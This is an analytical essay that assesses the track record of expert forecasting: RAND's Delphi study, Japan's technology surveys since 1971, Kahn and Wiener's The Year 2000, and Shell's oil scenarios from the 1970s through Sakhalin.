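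Rewording could turn a hard question into an easier one. The automation panel first considered whether computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the experts answered "never". By the fourth round, the question was when a machine would be able to answer IQ tests printed in English and score above 150. The median answer was 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. The experts agreed far more closely on this question, but no such machine existed by 2000.

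A little arithmetic shows why agreement proves so little. Suppose that each expert's estimate is the truth plus two errors, one that the whole panel shares and one that is the expert's own:

estimate = truth + shared error + individual error

Averaging many experts' forecasts cancels their individual errors, and convergence makes those errors smaller, but neither reduces an error the experts share. If they all date the lunar base from the same NASA timetable, another round of questions will bring their answers closer together without making them more accurate.

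Ten years after the study, RAND published Sackman's critique of the Delphi method, *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman called conventional Delphi "unreliable" and "scientifically unvalidated", and recommended replacing it with rigorous questionnaires and controlled experiments. He allowed that it might be useful as an informal way of stimulating ideas, but argued that nobody should otherwise use it until experiments had established its principles.

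Gordon and Helmer had already answered some of these objections in 1964. They did not claim that their predictions were reliable, but argued that the same objections applied "with even greater force" to less systematic ways of using expert judgment. Governments were going to plan decades ahead anyway, so the choice was between explicit and unspoken guesses. In 1977, *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* offered a more general defence, arguing that people should judge a forecast by how well it separates genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty, not by how much uncertainty it conveys.

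The 1977 standard is a good one, but it does not justify treating convergence as a sign of accuracy. When experts exchange reasons and still disagree, as they did about linking brains to computers, the remaining spread may well reflect genuine uncertainty. When they come to agree, an outsider cannot tell whether they have removed avoidable uncertainty or hidden genuine uncertainty. Sackman was right that only a comparison with outcomes can settle this, and the defenders were right that it should include alternatives such as a single expert, a committee or a trend line. A trend line, for example, predicted the population in 2000 more accurately than the panel did.

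### Japan's surveys since 1971

Japan has the longest record for checking the method. Its government has surveyed experts about every five years since 1971, usually looking about thirty years ahead. Each of the first five surveys drew more than 1,300 responses, far more than RAND's. Yokoo (2011) reported in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that about 70% of the topics in those five surveys had come true, at least in part.

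Much of that figure comes from topics that were realized only in part. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (Institute for Future Engineering, 未来工学研究所, 2011) gives results for each survey about twenty years after it took place. The results appear to divide as follows, with the number of topics taken from Yokoo.

| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
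| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Across the five surveys, about 18% of topics had fully come true after twenty years. This figure is a little harsh on the experts, because they expected some topics to take more than twenty years. But partial realisation is a generous category. By the end of 2009, the assessors had given partial credit to two 1992 topics, one on artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process and one on space tourism around the Earth.

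The latest check, the Institute for Future Engineering's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), had a similar overall result. It assessed 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys and found that about 70% had come true fully or in part. Assessors first looked for press releases and news reports, then asked experts about the unclear cases. The check included only those fifth-survey topics that an earlier check had marked as unrealised, which made the test harder. But a topic could earn partial credit if its definition was unclear and something like it had happened.

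Neither 70% figure measures how accurate the dates were. Yokoo explained that the assessors did not compare forecast years with actual ones, because it is often hard to say exactly when a forecast came true. The examples suggest large errors in both directions. In 1977, experts expected a way to prevent the spread of cancer through the body by 1993. In the 1992 survey the expected date was 2007 or later, and in the ninth survey, carried out in 2009 and 2010, it was 2023, with general clinical use by 2032. In the sixth survey, experts predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would become possible in 2015. They answered just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997.

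The direction of the error depended partly on the field. In the 1992 survey, 46 life-science topics were forecast for after 2010, and 29 of them had come true at least in part by the end of 2009. Energy and space also had many distant forecast dates, but only one or two topics came true early. Yokoo attributed the early results to the difficulty of predicting sudden advances and to the use of the median, which can hide the forecasts of a minority who expect such an advance.

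The wording of a topic also affects whether it counts as realised. The assessors marked a worldwide ISDN network, a digital telephone system, as unrealised because another technology had replaced it, and electronic newspapers delivered by broadcast as unrealised because demand was low. The internet now connects almost every country, and millions of people read newspapers on it. The experts had foreseen what people would want to do but had specified the wrong equipment. A topic that describes only the use is more likely to come true but less helpful to a company deciding what to build.

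There is less evidence on whether these surveys improved decisions than on whether their forecasts came true. Gordon and Helmer claimed only that the number of future surprises "may have been reduced a little", and that the questions had made some respondents think. Japan's surveys are more directly tied to policy, since they are meant to supply evidence for the government's science and technology plans. But a ministry can use a survey without making better decisions than it would have made without it, and a realisation rate doesn't measure whether its decisions were better.

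The most recent survey no longer relies on Delphi alone. Kurogi (黒木), in *第 12 回科学技術予測調査*, described an exercise that ran from 2022 to 2024 and also included a search for early signs of change, workshops on the futures people would like, and scenarios of Japanese society. NISTEP, the government institute that runs the surveys, reported in its request for respondents, *【アンケート】第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), that the Delphi part covered about 836 topics in eight fields and looked ahead to 2055.

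## Kahn and Wiener's The Year 2000 (1967)

Three years after Gordon and Helmer turned a checklist into a picture of one future, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which contained both a long list of predictions and a set of scenarios. Kahn had made his name as a nuclear strategist at RAND. In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation whose staff supplied five years of material for the book. The book's scenarios and predictions are easier to compare than they usually are, because the same people made both in the same year and looked ahead to the same date.

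### The surprise-free projection

Kahn and Wiener explained their approach in an article for *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. They started with trends that had lasted for decades or centuries and grouped thirteen of them into one "multifold trend". It included growing wealth, the spread of cities, the accumulation of scientific knowledge and a rising capacity for mass destruction. They then estimated future population and output. The result was a *surprise-free projection*, which they defined as one that "seems less surprising than any other specific possibility".

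Kahn and Wiener extrapolated trends but also took account of theory and evidence about how those trends were likely to change. As a result, their surprise-free figure for world population in 2000 was 6.4 billion, compared with 7.2 billion from a naive extrapolation. They left out anything dramatic, such as invasions, revolutions, famines, depressions and new mass movements.

Kahn and Wiener expected surprises in the next 33 years. They concluded that forecasters in 1900 and 1933 would probably have missed most of what followed, including two world wars, the Great Depression and the end of the European empires. A surprise-free future can be more likely than any other single future and still be unlikely. If a dozen independent surprises each had a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding them all would be only 28%.

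The "standard world" was the surprise-free projection with more detail. Kahn and Wiener admitted that many futures seemed about equally likely and that they had to choose among them almost arbitrarily. They then described eight "canonical variations" in three groups.

| Kind of world | Variations |
|---|---|
| More integrated | Oriented to stability; oriented to development |
| More inward-looking | Eroded Communist movement; eroded democratic morale with some Communist dynamism; dynamic Europe or Japan |
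| In greater disarray | Eroded Communist movement; dynamic Communist movement with some erosion of democratic morale; dynamic Europe or Japan |

The eight variations differed in their politics but hardly in their economics. In all of them, the ten major powers grew roughly as they did in the standard world. Kahn and Wiener thought it reasonable to expect an integrated world to grow faster than a disorderly one, but they did not build this into the scenarios. They also assumed that long-established countries would see few changes to their borders, and that even the most violent worlds would avoid a large central war. Later chapters explored nuclear wars, a major depression and a stagnating world economy, but as separate "nightmares".

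### One hundred innovations

The book's best-known list contains 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. They expected most readers to see the first 25 as progress and the next 25 as controversial. They included the other 50 for their interest and to show that such a list "can be produced fairly easily". Two shorter lists contain 25 "less likely but important possibilities" and ten "far-out" ones. The items on the main list have no dates, so a forecast counts as correct if the innovation arrived at any time before the end of 2000.

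Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to judge the 100 items. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, they worked independently and used a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo", for a truly remarkable prediction that had come true
2. "Okay", for a good prediction that had come true
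3. "Not Yet", for something that might still happen
4. "Oops", for a prediction that was just wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted an item as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the items passed. Muehlhauser lists the four best-rated and four worst-rated items.

| Best-rated | Worst-rated |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, worldwide and local | Human hibernation for months or years |
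| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power |
| Direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers | Cheap and reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles |
| Many uses for lasers and masers (the microwave equivalent) | Human hibernation for hours or days |

An item could fail even if seven of the eight judges thought it had come true, because seven ratings of "Okay" and one of "Not Yet" averaged 2.125, which missed the pass mark. The scale also mixed accuracy with surprise, since a "Bingo" had to be remarkable as well as correct. But Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, got a similar result when he scored the same list alone after rereading Albright's study. He judged that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and that another 25% were close. He had hoped for better, having put his own and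 his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%.

### Why computing did better

Albright divided the items into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct. According to the Bell Labs abstract of the study, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), the success rate was 50% or less in every other field, including health, transport, defence and materials. If computers and communication supplied 20 of the 100 items, the success rate for the other 80 was about 36%.

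Albright's explanation is that computing and communication were already steadily improving in capability and falling in cost by 1967. Cheaper equipment let more people experiment with new uses, which kept the trend going. Albright therefore advised forecasters to look for similar trends in other technologies.

This advice is sensible but easier to follow in hindsight. Aircraft had also been getting faster for decades, and Kahn and Wiener expected "giant supersonic jets". Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, pointed out that a transatlantic flight in 1999 was essentially the same service as in 1969. Kay thought anyone who had projected the past pace of change in transport, materials and medicine would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large field in which the same method would have predicted too little. A forecaster in 1967 could not tell from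 a long record of progress which trends would continue.

The four best-rated forecasts were also fairly safe. Engineers had built the first laser in 1960, communications satellites were already in orbit and large companies were buying computers. Kay complained that Kahn and Wiener missed miniaturisation and expected people to use terminals connected to a huge central computer. That is a little harsh, because the list includes pocket phones (with a "perhaps") and home computers that would "communicate with outside world". But the entry for computers shared by homes and businesses on a metered basis suggests that they expected many people to rent computing power.

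Several of the forecasts that had not come true by 2000 have come true since. In the 2020s, drugs such as semaglutide made "relatively effective appetite and weight control" available to millions. SpaceX first reused a recovered orbital booster in 2017, and since 2022 many people have used chatbots as "a general intellectual collaborator", in Kahn and Wiener's phrase. Extending the deadline by 25 years would raise the list's score, but a company that had planned a weight-loss business around the original deadline would have waited decades for its product.

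### How confident were the authors?

A 45% success rate is worse if Kahn and Wiener were confident in their forecasts, and Muehlhauser argues that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive. His main evidence is a passage introducing the list. They wrote that for each item one could find "a responsible opinion" that it was very likely before 2000, and added, "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates."

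The passage could mean that Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95% of the innovations to arrive, or that they agreed that 90 to 95% of them were individually very likely. Muehlhauser suggests that "a great likelihood" might mean a probability of 65% to 90%. Even at 65%, they should have expected about 60 of the innovations to arrive.

To decide between these meanings, Muehlhauser turned to the list of 25 less likely possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". An even-money bet has a 50% chance of winning. Changing the odds by a factor of five in either direction gives odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or a probability between about 17% and 83%. Since Kahn and Wiener considered these 25 innovations "substantially less likely" than the original 100, Muehlhauser inferred that they must have given each of the 100 a probability above 83%.

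That inference works only if the two lists do not overlap in probability. Kahn and Wiener may have meant that the second list was less likely as a whole. If a typical item had a 75% chance on the first list and a 50% chance on the second, "substantially less likely" would still be a fair description, and some items on the first list could be well below 83%. Muehlhauser has some support from their article in Daedalus, where they wrote that innovation would "almost certainly occur" in all 100 areas. However, the heading above the list used only the word "likely", and innovation in an area is a weaker claim than the arrival of a particular product.

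The logarithmic score depends heavily on the interpretation. With 45 successes in 100, a forecaster would average −1.46 by giving every item a 92.5% chance, −0.89 by giving every item 75%, and −0.69 by giving every item 50%, as someone who knew nothing would. Kahn and Wiener were therefore overconfident under either interpretation, but far more so under Muehlhauser's. If he is right, they did much worse than untrained people answering general-knowledge questions, who tend to be right 70% to 80% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure.

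High confidence was much more reasonable for the computing and communication forecasts, 80% of which were correct. Assigning each a probability of 92.5% gives an average score of −0.58, better than the −0.69 from assigning 50%. Kahn and Wiener's mistake was to be about as confident about hibernation as about business computers.

### Objections to the scoring

Many of the items are too vague to score reliably. Twenty-one of the 100 begin with "new", as in "New techniques in adult education", and some new technique was very likely to appear within 33 years. Albright's judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true, and Muehlhauser noticed that they disagreed most about ambiguously worded items. Some items also combine several predictions. One covers permanently occupied satellites, lunar installations and interplanetary travel. Astronauts have lived continuously on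 the International Space Station since November 2000, so the first of these came true about two months before the end of 2000, but the other two have not happened.

The study also has no baseline. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were, so the 45% figure can't show whether Kahn and Wiener had better judgment than their contemporaries, and it is almost useless as a measure of skill. The missing baseline doesn't weaken the charge of overconfidence, which depends only on what they claimed and what happened.

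Kahn and Wiener's defenders can also point out that the two men denied that the book was an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Daniel Bell, who chaired the commission behind the Daedalus issue, similarly wrote that the serious work lay in defining alternatives. Muehlhauser replied that the book contains hundreds of statements that read most naturally as predictions. Journalists read them that way too. In August 1967 a New Zealand newspaper story, Press' *Year 2000* (1967), said Wiener had "predicted" that almost half of Americans would live in three giant urban areas.

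The disclaimer is fair for the scenarios, which Kahn and Wiener presented as devices for exploring possibilities, but much less convincing for a list of innovations they described as "very likely". Kahn had pointed out why a forecaster might prefer the softer description. At a 1965 meeting of Bell's commission, he said that people who merely describe a future world and get it wrong bear less responsibility than those who recommend policies.

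### Three surprises the scenarios missed

No one appears to have published scores for the eight variations, as Albright did for the list. The oil shocks of the 1970s, the end of the Soviet Union and the rise of China provide a rough test of the variations.

None of the eight variations is about oil or any other shortage. Kahn and Wiener expected the United States to become less dependent on cheap or convenient raw materials as services replaced farming, mining and manufacturing. But the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974 and rose sharply again after the Iranian revolution of 1979. They had treated economic stagnation as a surprise and left it out of the standard world, although they discussed it elsewhere in the book.

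Kahn became little more cautious about growth after the first shock. In *Hudson Standard World #1*, Kahn and Martel (1974) revised the standard world in September 1974 and suggested that, barring a severe recession, world output might grow by up to 6% a year over the next decade, compared with 5% in the 1950s and 1960s. Actual growth averaged a little over 3% a year between 1975 and 1985. They also projected world output of $15 trillion to $20 trillion in 2000, in 1974 dollars, but the outcome was about $12 trillion.

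The scenarios came closer to anticipating the end of the Soviet Union. Two of the eight variations had an "eroded" Communist movement, which describes the 1980s fairly well. But the rules for the whole set allowed at most minor border changes in long-established countries, which excluded the break-up of the Soviet state. The standard world gave the Soviet Union 350 million people in 2000, and Kahn and Wiener listed East Germany as a rising power. According to a reader's account of the book, Patheos' *What will life be like . . . in the year 2000?* (2017), they expected the Soviet Union to stay communist, become less threatening and give its allies some independence. In 1990 East Germany joined West Germany, and in 1991 the Soviet Union split into fifteen countries.

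Kahn and Wiener considered "an economically dynamic China, with 10 per cent annual growth rate" but excluded it from their surprise-free projection. According to official figures, China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year from 1978 to 2000. They had noticed that Chinese communities prospered almost everywhere outside China, but thought it unlikely, or at best an open question, that China would regain its former standing. A company that planned only for the eight variations would have missed China's growth.

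Kahn and Wiener should not be credited with foreseeing everything they excluded. "Civil strife and revolution" and "new religious philosophies or other mass movements" are so broad that they were bound to fit something. The second could describe political Islam, although Patheos found no inkling of Islamic fundamentalism in the book. The remark about China deserves more credit because it specifies a country and a growth rate. RAND's panels had thought of pocket-sized computers, but the survey organisers dropped them when choosing which items to pursue. Kahn and Wiener left out China's growth because they insisted that their main projection contain no surprises and then kept every variation close to it.

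In their standard world, Kahn and Wiener correctly expected Japan to rise again, the United States and the Soviet Union to lose some of their relative power, and the major powers to avoid a world war.

### The projections for 2000

The numerical projections are easier to check than the political stories. Kahn and Wiener projected each country's population and gross national product (GNP), the total value of its output. They sorted countries into bands by GNP per person in 1965 dollars. The outcomes below for individual countries use market exchange rates and account for a roughly 4.4-fold rise in American prices between 1965 and 2000.

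| Projection for 2000 | Standard world | Approximate outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 6.4 billion | 6.1 billion |
| US population | 320 million | 282 million |
| US GNP | Below $1.5 trillion to nearly $4 trillion, with the best estimate near the top | $2.3 trillion |
| Japan, output per person | Above $4,000 | $8,900 |
| South Korea, output per person | $1,500 to $4,000 | $2,800 |
| China, output per person | $200 to $600 | $220 |
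| India, output per person | $200 to $600 | $100 |
| Soviet Union, output per person | Above $4,000 | Russia, $400 |

The surprise-free forecast for world population was 0.3 billion too high, while the naive extrapolation was 1.1 billion too high and the RAND panel's forecast was 1 billion too low. On this question, Kahn and Wiener clearly improved on the trend by adjusting it for what they knew about population growth.

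The projection for American output shows the advantage of a range. Growing from $692 billion in 1965 to the top of the range, $4 trillion, would have taken about 5.1% a year, while reaching the bottom, $1.5 trillion, would have taken only 2.2%. Actual growth was about 3.5%, well inside the range but far below the best estimate. The range was wide, with a top more than two and a half times its bottom, but someone planning for all of it would have been better prepared than someone who relied on the best estimate.

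The forecast for South Korea was bold and correct. The country produced only about $100 per person in 1965, so placing it among the mass-consumption societies of 2000 took more insight than predicting that companies would use computers. China's income also fell just inside its band, even though the standard world excluded the growth rate China achieved. China had started from a very low level and grew unevenly until the late 1970s. The forecast could therefore be right about China's income in 2000 but wrong about how China would reach it and its growth rate at the time. Adjusting for lower prices in poor countries would put India inside its band and China slightly above its own.

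The forecasts for the three urban areas varied in accuracy. Kahn and Wiener expected almost 80 million people to live between Boston and Washington, in a region they called "Boswash", but the actual number was about 50 million. They expected at least 20 million in "Sansan", along the Californian coast, and the strip from Santa Barbara to San Diego had about that many.

### Did anyone decide better?

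Bell's commission argued about this before the book appeared. Commission member Donald Schon said that if the group produced views of the future, it should also design a process for using them. Kahn objected that a committee meeting only three times could not also produce a programme of action, and remarked that it was "very easy to influence the government today". Fred Iklé, another member, complained in the same issue of Daedalus that much writing about the future consisted of random predictions that would not affect anyone's actions. He thought a prediction meant to guide action should help people choose between alternatives.

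By that standard, the list of 100 innovations offered little help. It did not rank the items by likelihood, give them separate dates or connect them to particular decisions. The scenarios were better suited to planning, because a government could ask how its alliances would fare in a more inward-looking world. Kahn's work reached influential people. A copy of the 1974 memorandum is in the files of Richard Cheney, who worked in Gerald Ford's White House, and Kahn's scenarios influenced the planners at Shell. But the file copy shows only that someone received the memorandum, and there is no clear evidence that *The Year 2000* led a government or company to make a better decision.

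## Shell's scenarios and the oil shocks

Herman Kahn's most famous followers worked at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, traces Shell's scenarios to an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute in 1967. The usual story is that Shell then foresaw the 1973 oil crisis and so did better than its rivals. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* makes the first claim in its title, and Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, repeat that Shell anticipated the rise in prices in one of its scenarios. The story helped to spread the method. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, cite an American government report that estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed derived from Shell's process.

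### Why Shell gave up its planning system

In 1965 Shell introduced a computer-driven system called Unified Planning Machinery (UPM), which covered every stage from the oil well to the petrol station. It looked six years ahead, the first year in detail and the next five in outline. Pierre Wack, a French economist who ran Shell's scenario work for much of the 1970s, wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that six years was too short because oil projects had such long lead times, and that the system suited only a world of "more of the same". This is the account of the man who replaced UPM, but Wilkinson and Kupers also report that UPM got a lot wrong even within six years.

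Also in 1965, Shell assigned Ted Newland, a company veteran, to think about the future. Newland wrote a study of the year 2000, and a dozen of Shell's larger businesses later tried looking 15 years ahead. They concluded that spare production capacity would soon vanish, that the world would depend on the Middle East for extra oil, and that the producers there would not let output rise enough to meet demand. If so, UPM's forecasts were probably wrong. Shell tried scenarios alongside UPM in 1971 and extended them in 1972. In 1973 it recommended them to the whole group and began phasing out UPM.

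Wack had already tried the method at Shell's French company. He built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, how much natural gas there would be and whether France would open up its oil market. The scenarios were no help, because each pointed to a different and obvious strategy.

### Predetermined elements and uncertainties

Wack's remedy was to look first for *predetermined elements*, which he defined as events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream can expect a flood within days. A scenario set should include the flood in every scenario and vary only what remains uncertain.

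Wack and Newland's team looked for the predetermined elements in the oil market by asking what each producing country would want. Iran could spend all it earned, but its reserves would start to shrink within about five years, so it would do better to raise prices than to keep raising output. Saudi Arabia had ample reserves but could not usefully spend the income from the 20 million barrels a day that oil companies hoped it would pump by 1985. The planners sorted the main exporters by reserves and by capacity to spend, and found none that had both the oil to meet rising demand and a good reason to sell it.

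Wack concluded that a shortage and a sharp price rise were predetermined, but that the date, the size of the rise and the reaction of governments were uncertain.

The comparison with rain makes this argument look stronger than it is, because governments and motorists can change their behaviour in ways that fallen rain cannot. *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022) reports that Shell's planners expected world oil demand to double by 1985. It rose by only about 30% between 1970 and 1985, partly because higher prices led people to use less. The planners were right about the next few years, when cars and power stations could not change much, but demand over fifteen years was not predetermined.

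### Six scenarios and one main expectation

The first formal set, in 1971, had four scenarios. The first continued the trends in UPM. In the second, producing governments tripled their tax on each barrel, which slowed growth. In the third, economic growth was halved, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. In all four, producers raised their taxes in 1975, when their Tehran agreement with oil companies was due for renegotiation. Shell's top managers found nothing in the set to act on.

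In September 1972 the planners presented six scenarios in two families.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| A1 | Oil supply falls short around 1975, and private companies solve the problem |
| A2 | Supply falls short, and governments step in |
| A3 | Supply falls short, and nobody solves the problem |
| B1 | Ten years of low economic growth keep demand within supply |
| B2 | Producers and consumers cooperate, and consumers cut their use at once |
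| B3 | Enormous new supplies make any change unnecessary |

The planners did not believe in the B family, so the set was less broad than its even split between crisis and calm made it look. Wack called B2 "a totally artificial construct" and B3 the "three-miracles" scenario. B3 required oil companies to find huge reserves in every major oil region, producers to pump them as fast as consumers wished, and no war or accident to interrupt supply. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of meeting its target. If the regions were independent, the chance that three particular regions would all succeed was under 3%. Wack used the B scenarios to show managers how much they would have to believe to expect business as usual.

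Shell's scenario set, the most celebrated in business, was mainly an argument for one prediction, that oil supply would fall short, along with three ways the world might respond. If the prediction was good, it is stronger evidence for the value of careful causal reasoning than for that of long lists of scenarios.

Wack later thought that six scenarios were far too many, and regretted that they had no proper names. In a second article in 1985, he recalled telling a futurist that another set of six was "impenetrable". Shell cut the usual number to three by the mid-1970s, but managers tended to pick the middle one as a best guess. From 1989 Shell normally used two scenarios.

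### What Shell had written before the embargo

Michael Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, just after the crisis broke. His *History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) quotes the original booklets. The booklets, Wack's articles and Turnbull's work in British government archives together show fairly well what Shell expected.

| Date | Document or warning | What it said |
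|---|---|---|
| January 1971 | Planning study | No oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or $3.50 by 1985 |
| October 1971 | Shell chairman David Barran to Prime Minister Edward Heath | A major world energy crisis in 10 to 25 years |
| September 1972 | The six scenarios | In three of them, a supply disruption in 1975 |
| January 1973 | Planning book | A break in price and supply before 1980 in the A scenarios, with a top price of $6.15 |
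| May 1973 | Report on oil and the world economy, known as the "Pink Book" | One crisis scenario, resting on "an extreme assumption" |

In October 1973, during a war with Israel, Arab producers cut output and stopped selling oil to the United States. By January 1974 the price of oil had risen from about $2.50 a barrel to about $11. Shell's scenarios had put the disruption two years too late, and their highest price was little more than half the actual one. Turnbull's abstract says that in the late 1960s Shell predicted an embargo, but the documents described in the article predict only a supply gap around 1975.

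The planners did better on the cause. They expected producers to hold back oil for economic reasons, not as a weapon against Israel's allies, but one of the three miracles B3 required was that no war would break out in the region once spare capacity had gone. Arab producers had also tried an embargo during the 1967 war, and it failed largely because other countries could pump more, which they could no longer do by 1973. Shell's planners had identified the loss of spare capacity that made the second embargo so much more damaging than the first, and this deserves more credit than guessing the date by luck would.

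BP also warned the British government, and Andersson mentions a BP study predicting that OPEC, the exporters' organisation, would restrict supply. The figure closest to the outcome came from outside Shell. In May 1973 Heath's policy staff, who included former and seconded Shell employees, considered a crisis price of $9. Jefferson says he had privately given Barran an estimate of $10 to $12, which was almost exactly right, but the only evidence for this estimate is his own recollection.

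The participants disagree about when the most confident forecast appeared. Wack wrote that by 1973 the planners treated the disruption as certain, and he compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. According to Jefferson, a colleague, Gareth Price, came up with the term "the Rapids", which entered the scenarios in October 1974, a year after the embargo. Andersson dates the start of work on the Rapids to 1971, while strategy+business dates the name to 1975. Wilkinson and Kupers mention two energy-shortage scenarios that followed nine months after the January 1973 set, which would be October, the month of the embargo. Wack may well have reached his conclusion before the war, but the surviving booklets better support the more cautious forecasts of 1972 and early 1973.

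### What managers did differently

Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios in the months after he presented them. Many executives did not want to slow down the building of refineries and tankers during a boom. In 1973 the planners therefore added two "phantom" scenarios, which delayed the disruption by 5 and 15 years, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a crisis that did not come. This was sensible because it compared the consequences of preparing unnecessarily and failing to prepare, without requiring anyone to agree on a date. Even so, Wack admitted that the events of October converted any managers who still doubted.

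Wack says that Shell gave its national companies more independence, which helped them adjust after the shock. Jimmy Davidson, who headed planning at the time, credited Newland's team with Shell's move into coal and nuclear power. As part of that move, Shell bought half of General Atomic, an American reactor business, in 1973. The purchase is one of the clearest decisions traced to the early scenarios, and it was an expensive failure. Shell later concluded that it could not build the reactor profitably and gave up its share in 1981.

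Historians disagree about how much else changed. Bretton Fosbrook doubts that the scenarios affected Shell's operations at all, according to Turnbull, who believes that Wack's papers show some influence. Other writers credit the scenarios with too much. Vecchiato (2019), in *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment*, repeats the story that scenarios prepared Shell for the 1973 oil shock, and cites its gas plant in Brunei as evidence. But the plant opened in 1972, so Shell must have committed to building it before it had any influential scenarios.

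### The second oil shock and the price collapse

The Iranian revolution of 1978–79 caused the next big rise in oil prices. Jefferson says he had a hunch in March 1976 that opponents would overthrow the Shah, but that only one colleague on the scenario team agreed. Shell's five-year scenarios of June 1978 did mention a coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran as a possible political "accident". Shell deserves partial credit for coverage, since it mentioned the possibility but did not develop it into a scenario. Jefferson blames this on the optimism of Wack and Newland, who had taken seriously a scenario of peace and prosperity called "A New Belle Epoque". Davidson complained instead that the early work was "not a one man show" and that Wack gave his staff too little praise.

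Oil prices collapsed at the end of 1985 and fell below $15 a barrel in 1986. At least one scenario, "Hard Times", had included such a fall. Shell's European organisation issued it in November 1979, and in it prices rose sharply, fell and then partly recovered. Jefferson, who was responsible for the scenario, says he used it in 1981 to talk refinery planners out of an expansion that senior managers wanted. According to the introduction to Wack's first article, Shell also sold surplus oil in 1981 while its competitors were stockpiling. These are specific decisions, but both examples come from people with an interest in the method. The central planning team was slower, and Jefferson lists the price collapse among the things Shell failed to focus on in time. Wilkinson and Kupers say top management largely ignored the team's scenarios in the 1980s.

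### The Soviet Union, the financial crisis and shale gas

Peter Schwartz, who ran the scenario team in the early 1980s, made the best-known claim about the Soviet Union. In *The Art of the Long View* (1991), he described a 1983 scenario called "The Greening of Russia", in which the little-known Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and restructured the economy. Schwartz published this account six years after Gorbachev took office in 1985. If the scenario was as he described it, it was an impressive forecast of the reforms, though not of the break-up of the state. Shell's last global set before the break-up, in 1989, contrasted a world of rival trading blocs with one that put the environment first. The published summaries do not mention a Soviet collapse. Shell wrote its next set in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

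Shell's record on the 2008 financial crisis is mixed. Wilkinson and Kupers list the crisis among three events that did not fit the energy model Shell had built for its 2007 scenarios. But the planners had used the same model to work out what a deep recession would do to energy markets, which helped them give Shell's executives new recession scenarios within days of Lehman Brothers' collapse. By then, however, the American economy had been in recession for nine months. In 2011 Shell's *Signals & Signposts* updated the two published scenarios to account for the crisis.

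Shale gas was a clearer miss. American production grew more than fivefold between 2007 and 2012, and Wilkinson and Kupers include the boom among the events that did not fit the model. Shell had expected gas to become more important, but for a different reason. In 2004 one of its senior executives, Malcolm Brinded, named North America as a major market for imports of liquefied natural gas, which is gas cooled into a liquid so that ships can carry it. The United States became the world's largest exporter instead. A company that agreed with Shell about the importance of gas could still have built import terminals when export terminals were needed.

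### Shell in Russia

Vecchiato examined whether scenarios can help managers deal with events the scenarios did not include. The study followed Shell's oil and gas project off the Russian island of Sakhalin from 1994 to 2016, using documents and 26 interviews with Shell managers and outside experts.

In the early 2000s Shell's scenarios differed on whether gas or oil would be the main fuel, whether the pipelines and plants for exporting gas would matter more than those for oil, and whether Vladimir Putin's new government would welcome foreign companies or try to control the industry. The scenarios did not include the arrest of the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky in 2003, the export monopoly that the state gave to the gas company Gazprom, the doubling of the project's cost to $20 billion, or the government's suspension of the project's environmental licences in September 2006.

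Vecchiato argues that Shell's managers still reacted faster than their competitors, because they had learned from the scenarios that export facilities mattered most and that the Russian state was the main obstacle. Before starting the gas phase in 2003, the managers obtained a letter in which the government promised to honour their contract. In 2005 they agreed in principle to bring in Gazprom. After the government suspended the licences, they gave Gazprom control in less than three months. Shell's stake fell from 55% to 27.5%, the government restored the licences, and exports began in 2009. For almost nine years no other foreign company produced and exported gas from Russia. ExxonMobil, which ran a neighbouring project, resisted Gazprom and was still in a dispute over its gas in 2017.

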